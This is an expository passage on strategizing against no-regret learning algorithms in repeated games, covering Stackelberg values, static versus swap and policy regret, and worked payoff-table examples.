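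Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that the row player can average arbitrarily close to the 2.5 per round against any opponent with sublinear static regret. Suppose the row player plays D with probability 0.6 in each of 10,000 rounds. Right then earns the column player 0.2 more per round than Left. If the column player uses Hedge, its static regret is at most 118, so it plays Left at most about 590 times on average. The row player earns 2.4 against Right and 0.4 against Left, so it averages at least 2.28 per round. The proof requires that the opponent has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of the others always matches or beats. The row player also has to know the opponent's payoffs to choose the mix.

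Committing gives the row player a static regret of 0.6 per round at Right, since U would have earned 3.

Deng and colleagues also find that an opponent can earn no more than the Stackelberg value in zero-sum games, against a learner with only two actions, or against a learner with low *swap regret*. Swap regret is like internal regret, except that the benchmark may replace several actions at once. If the learner's swap regret is low, each action it played was nearly a best reply to the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner used that action, so the opponent earned at most about the Stackelberg value in those rounds.

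Learners with low static regret and three actions can do worse. In this example the leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best commitment earns the leader 0. But suppose the learner uses Hedge or another *mean-based* algorithm, which gives little probability to an action whose total payoff is well behind another's. The leader plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. Then the leader plays Bottom. Left loses its lead within $0.05T$ rounds, but Middle is so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 45% of the game, which earns the leader 2 in each of those rounds, or about 0.9 per round over the whole game. Middle would have earned the learner 1 more in each of those rounds, so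 the learner's swap regret is large. Its static regret is small, because Middle did badly in the first half.

Finding the best such plan is hard in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan that earns within a small fixed amount per round of the best sequence of actions against a mean-based learner. This holds even if the leader knows both payoff tables and the learner's exact algorithm, and may use mixed strategies. Their proof uses games that encode the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. In zero-sum games, planning ahead gains the leader little. A leader who plays a best response to the learner's current mixture in every round earns at least the game value, and no plan can beat the value by more than the learner's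 static regret.

The leader's guarantee of its Stackelberg value also weakens when it faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a leader facing two learners with low static regret earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. That value assumes the followers reply with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which such learners need not reach. The leader is guaranteed only a smaller amount, the value it gets if the followers' replies may be correlated.

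The leader may have to learn its own payoffs too. Then a player can fall far short of the Stackelberg value, as Donahue and colleagues showed with two games that are almost impossible to tell apart. Their more forgiving benchmark is achievable, but only if the leader takes account of the fact that the follower is learning as well. Consider this game, again with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
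|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Left is the follower's best reply to both rows, so the leader should choose Top. Suppose that both players first try all their actions equally often and then commit to the one that looked best, and that the leader finishes exploring first. While the follower is still alternating between columns, Top earns the leader 0.4 on average and Bottom earns 0.45, so the leader commits to Bottom. Once the follower settles on Left, both players earn 0.1 less in every round than they would have if the leader had chosen Top. If the leader instead ignores everything it sees until the follower has settled, both players' regrets are of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. No pair of algorithms can improve on $T^{2/3}$ in general, but $\sqrt T$ is possible if the players agree on which outcomes are noticeably different.

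### The case for the simpler measures

A learner can keep static regret low against every opponent, which is not possible with any of the reactive measures. Keeping policy regret low, for example, requires assumptions about the opponent's memory or temperament that the learner usually cannot check. Static regret is also easier to measure, because a player with full feedback can calculate it. The player never observes how the opponent would have behaved after a different history, so it can only estimate its policy regret by experimenting, and the experiments may provoke the opponent.

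In zero-sum games, a learner also gains less from considering reactions, because low static regret already secures the Stackelberg value on average, and nobody can steer an opponent with low static regret into yielding much more. The learner has more to gain in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can do better than at the equilibrium. In the game with U and D, the row player earns 2 instead of 1 if the players choose D and Right, while the column player still earns 1.

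Static regret is also the right measure if the other side does not react. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020), a drug company designs a clinical trial for each new drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. If the company bases its trials on the quality of past drugs and never on the regulator's past decisions, the regulator's static regret and policy regret are the same. Camara and colleagues recommend that the company limit itself in this way, since it can then predict the regulator's behaviour by assuming that the regulator has low regret. That assumption would be doubtful if the company did react, because a regulator who understood that the company was reacting would try to minimize its policy regret and could easily end up with high static regret.
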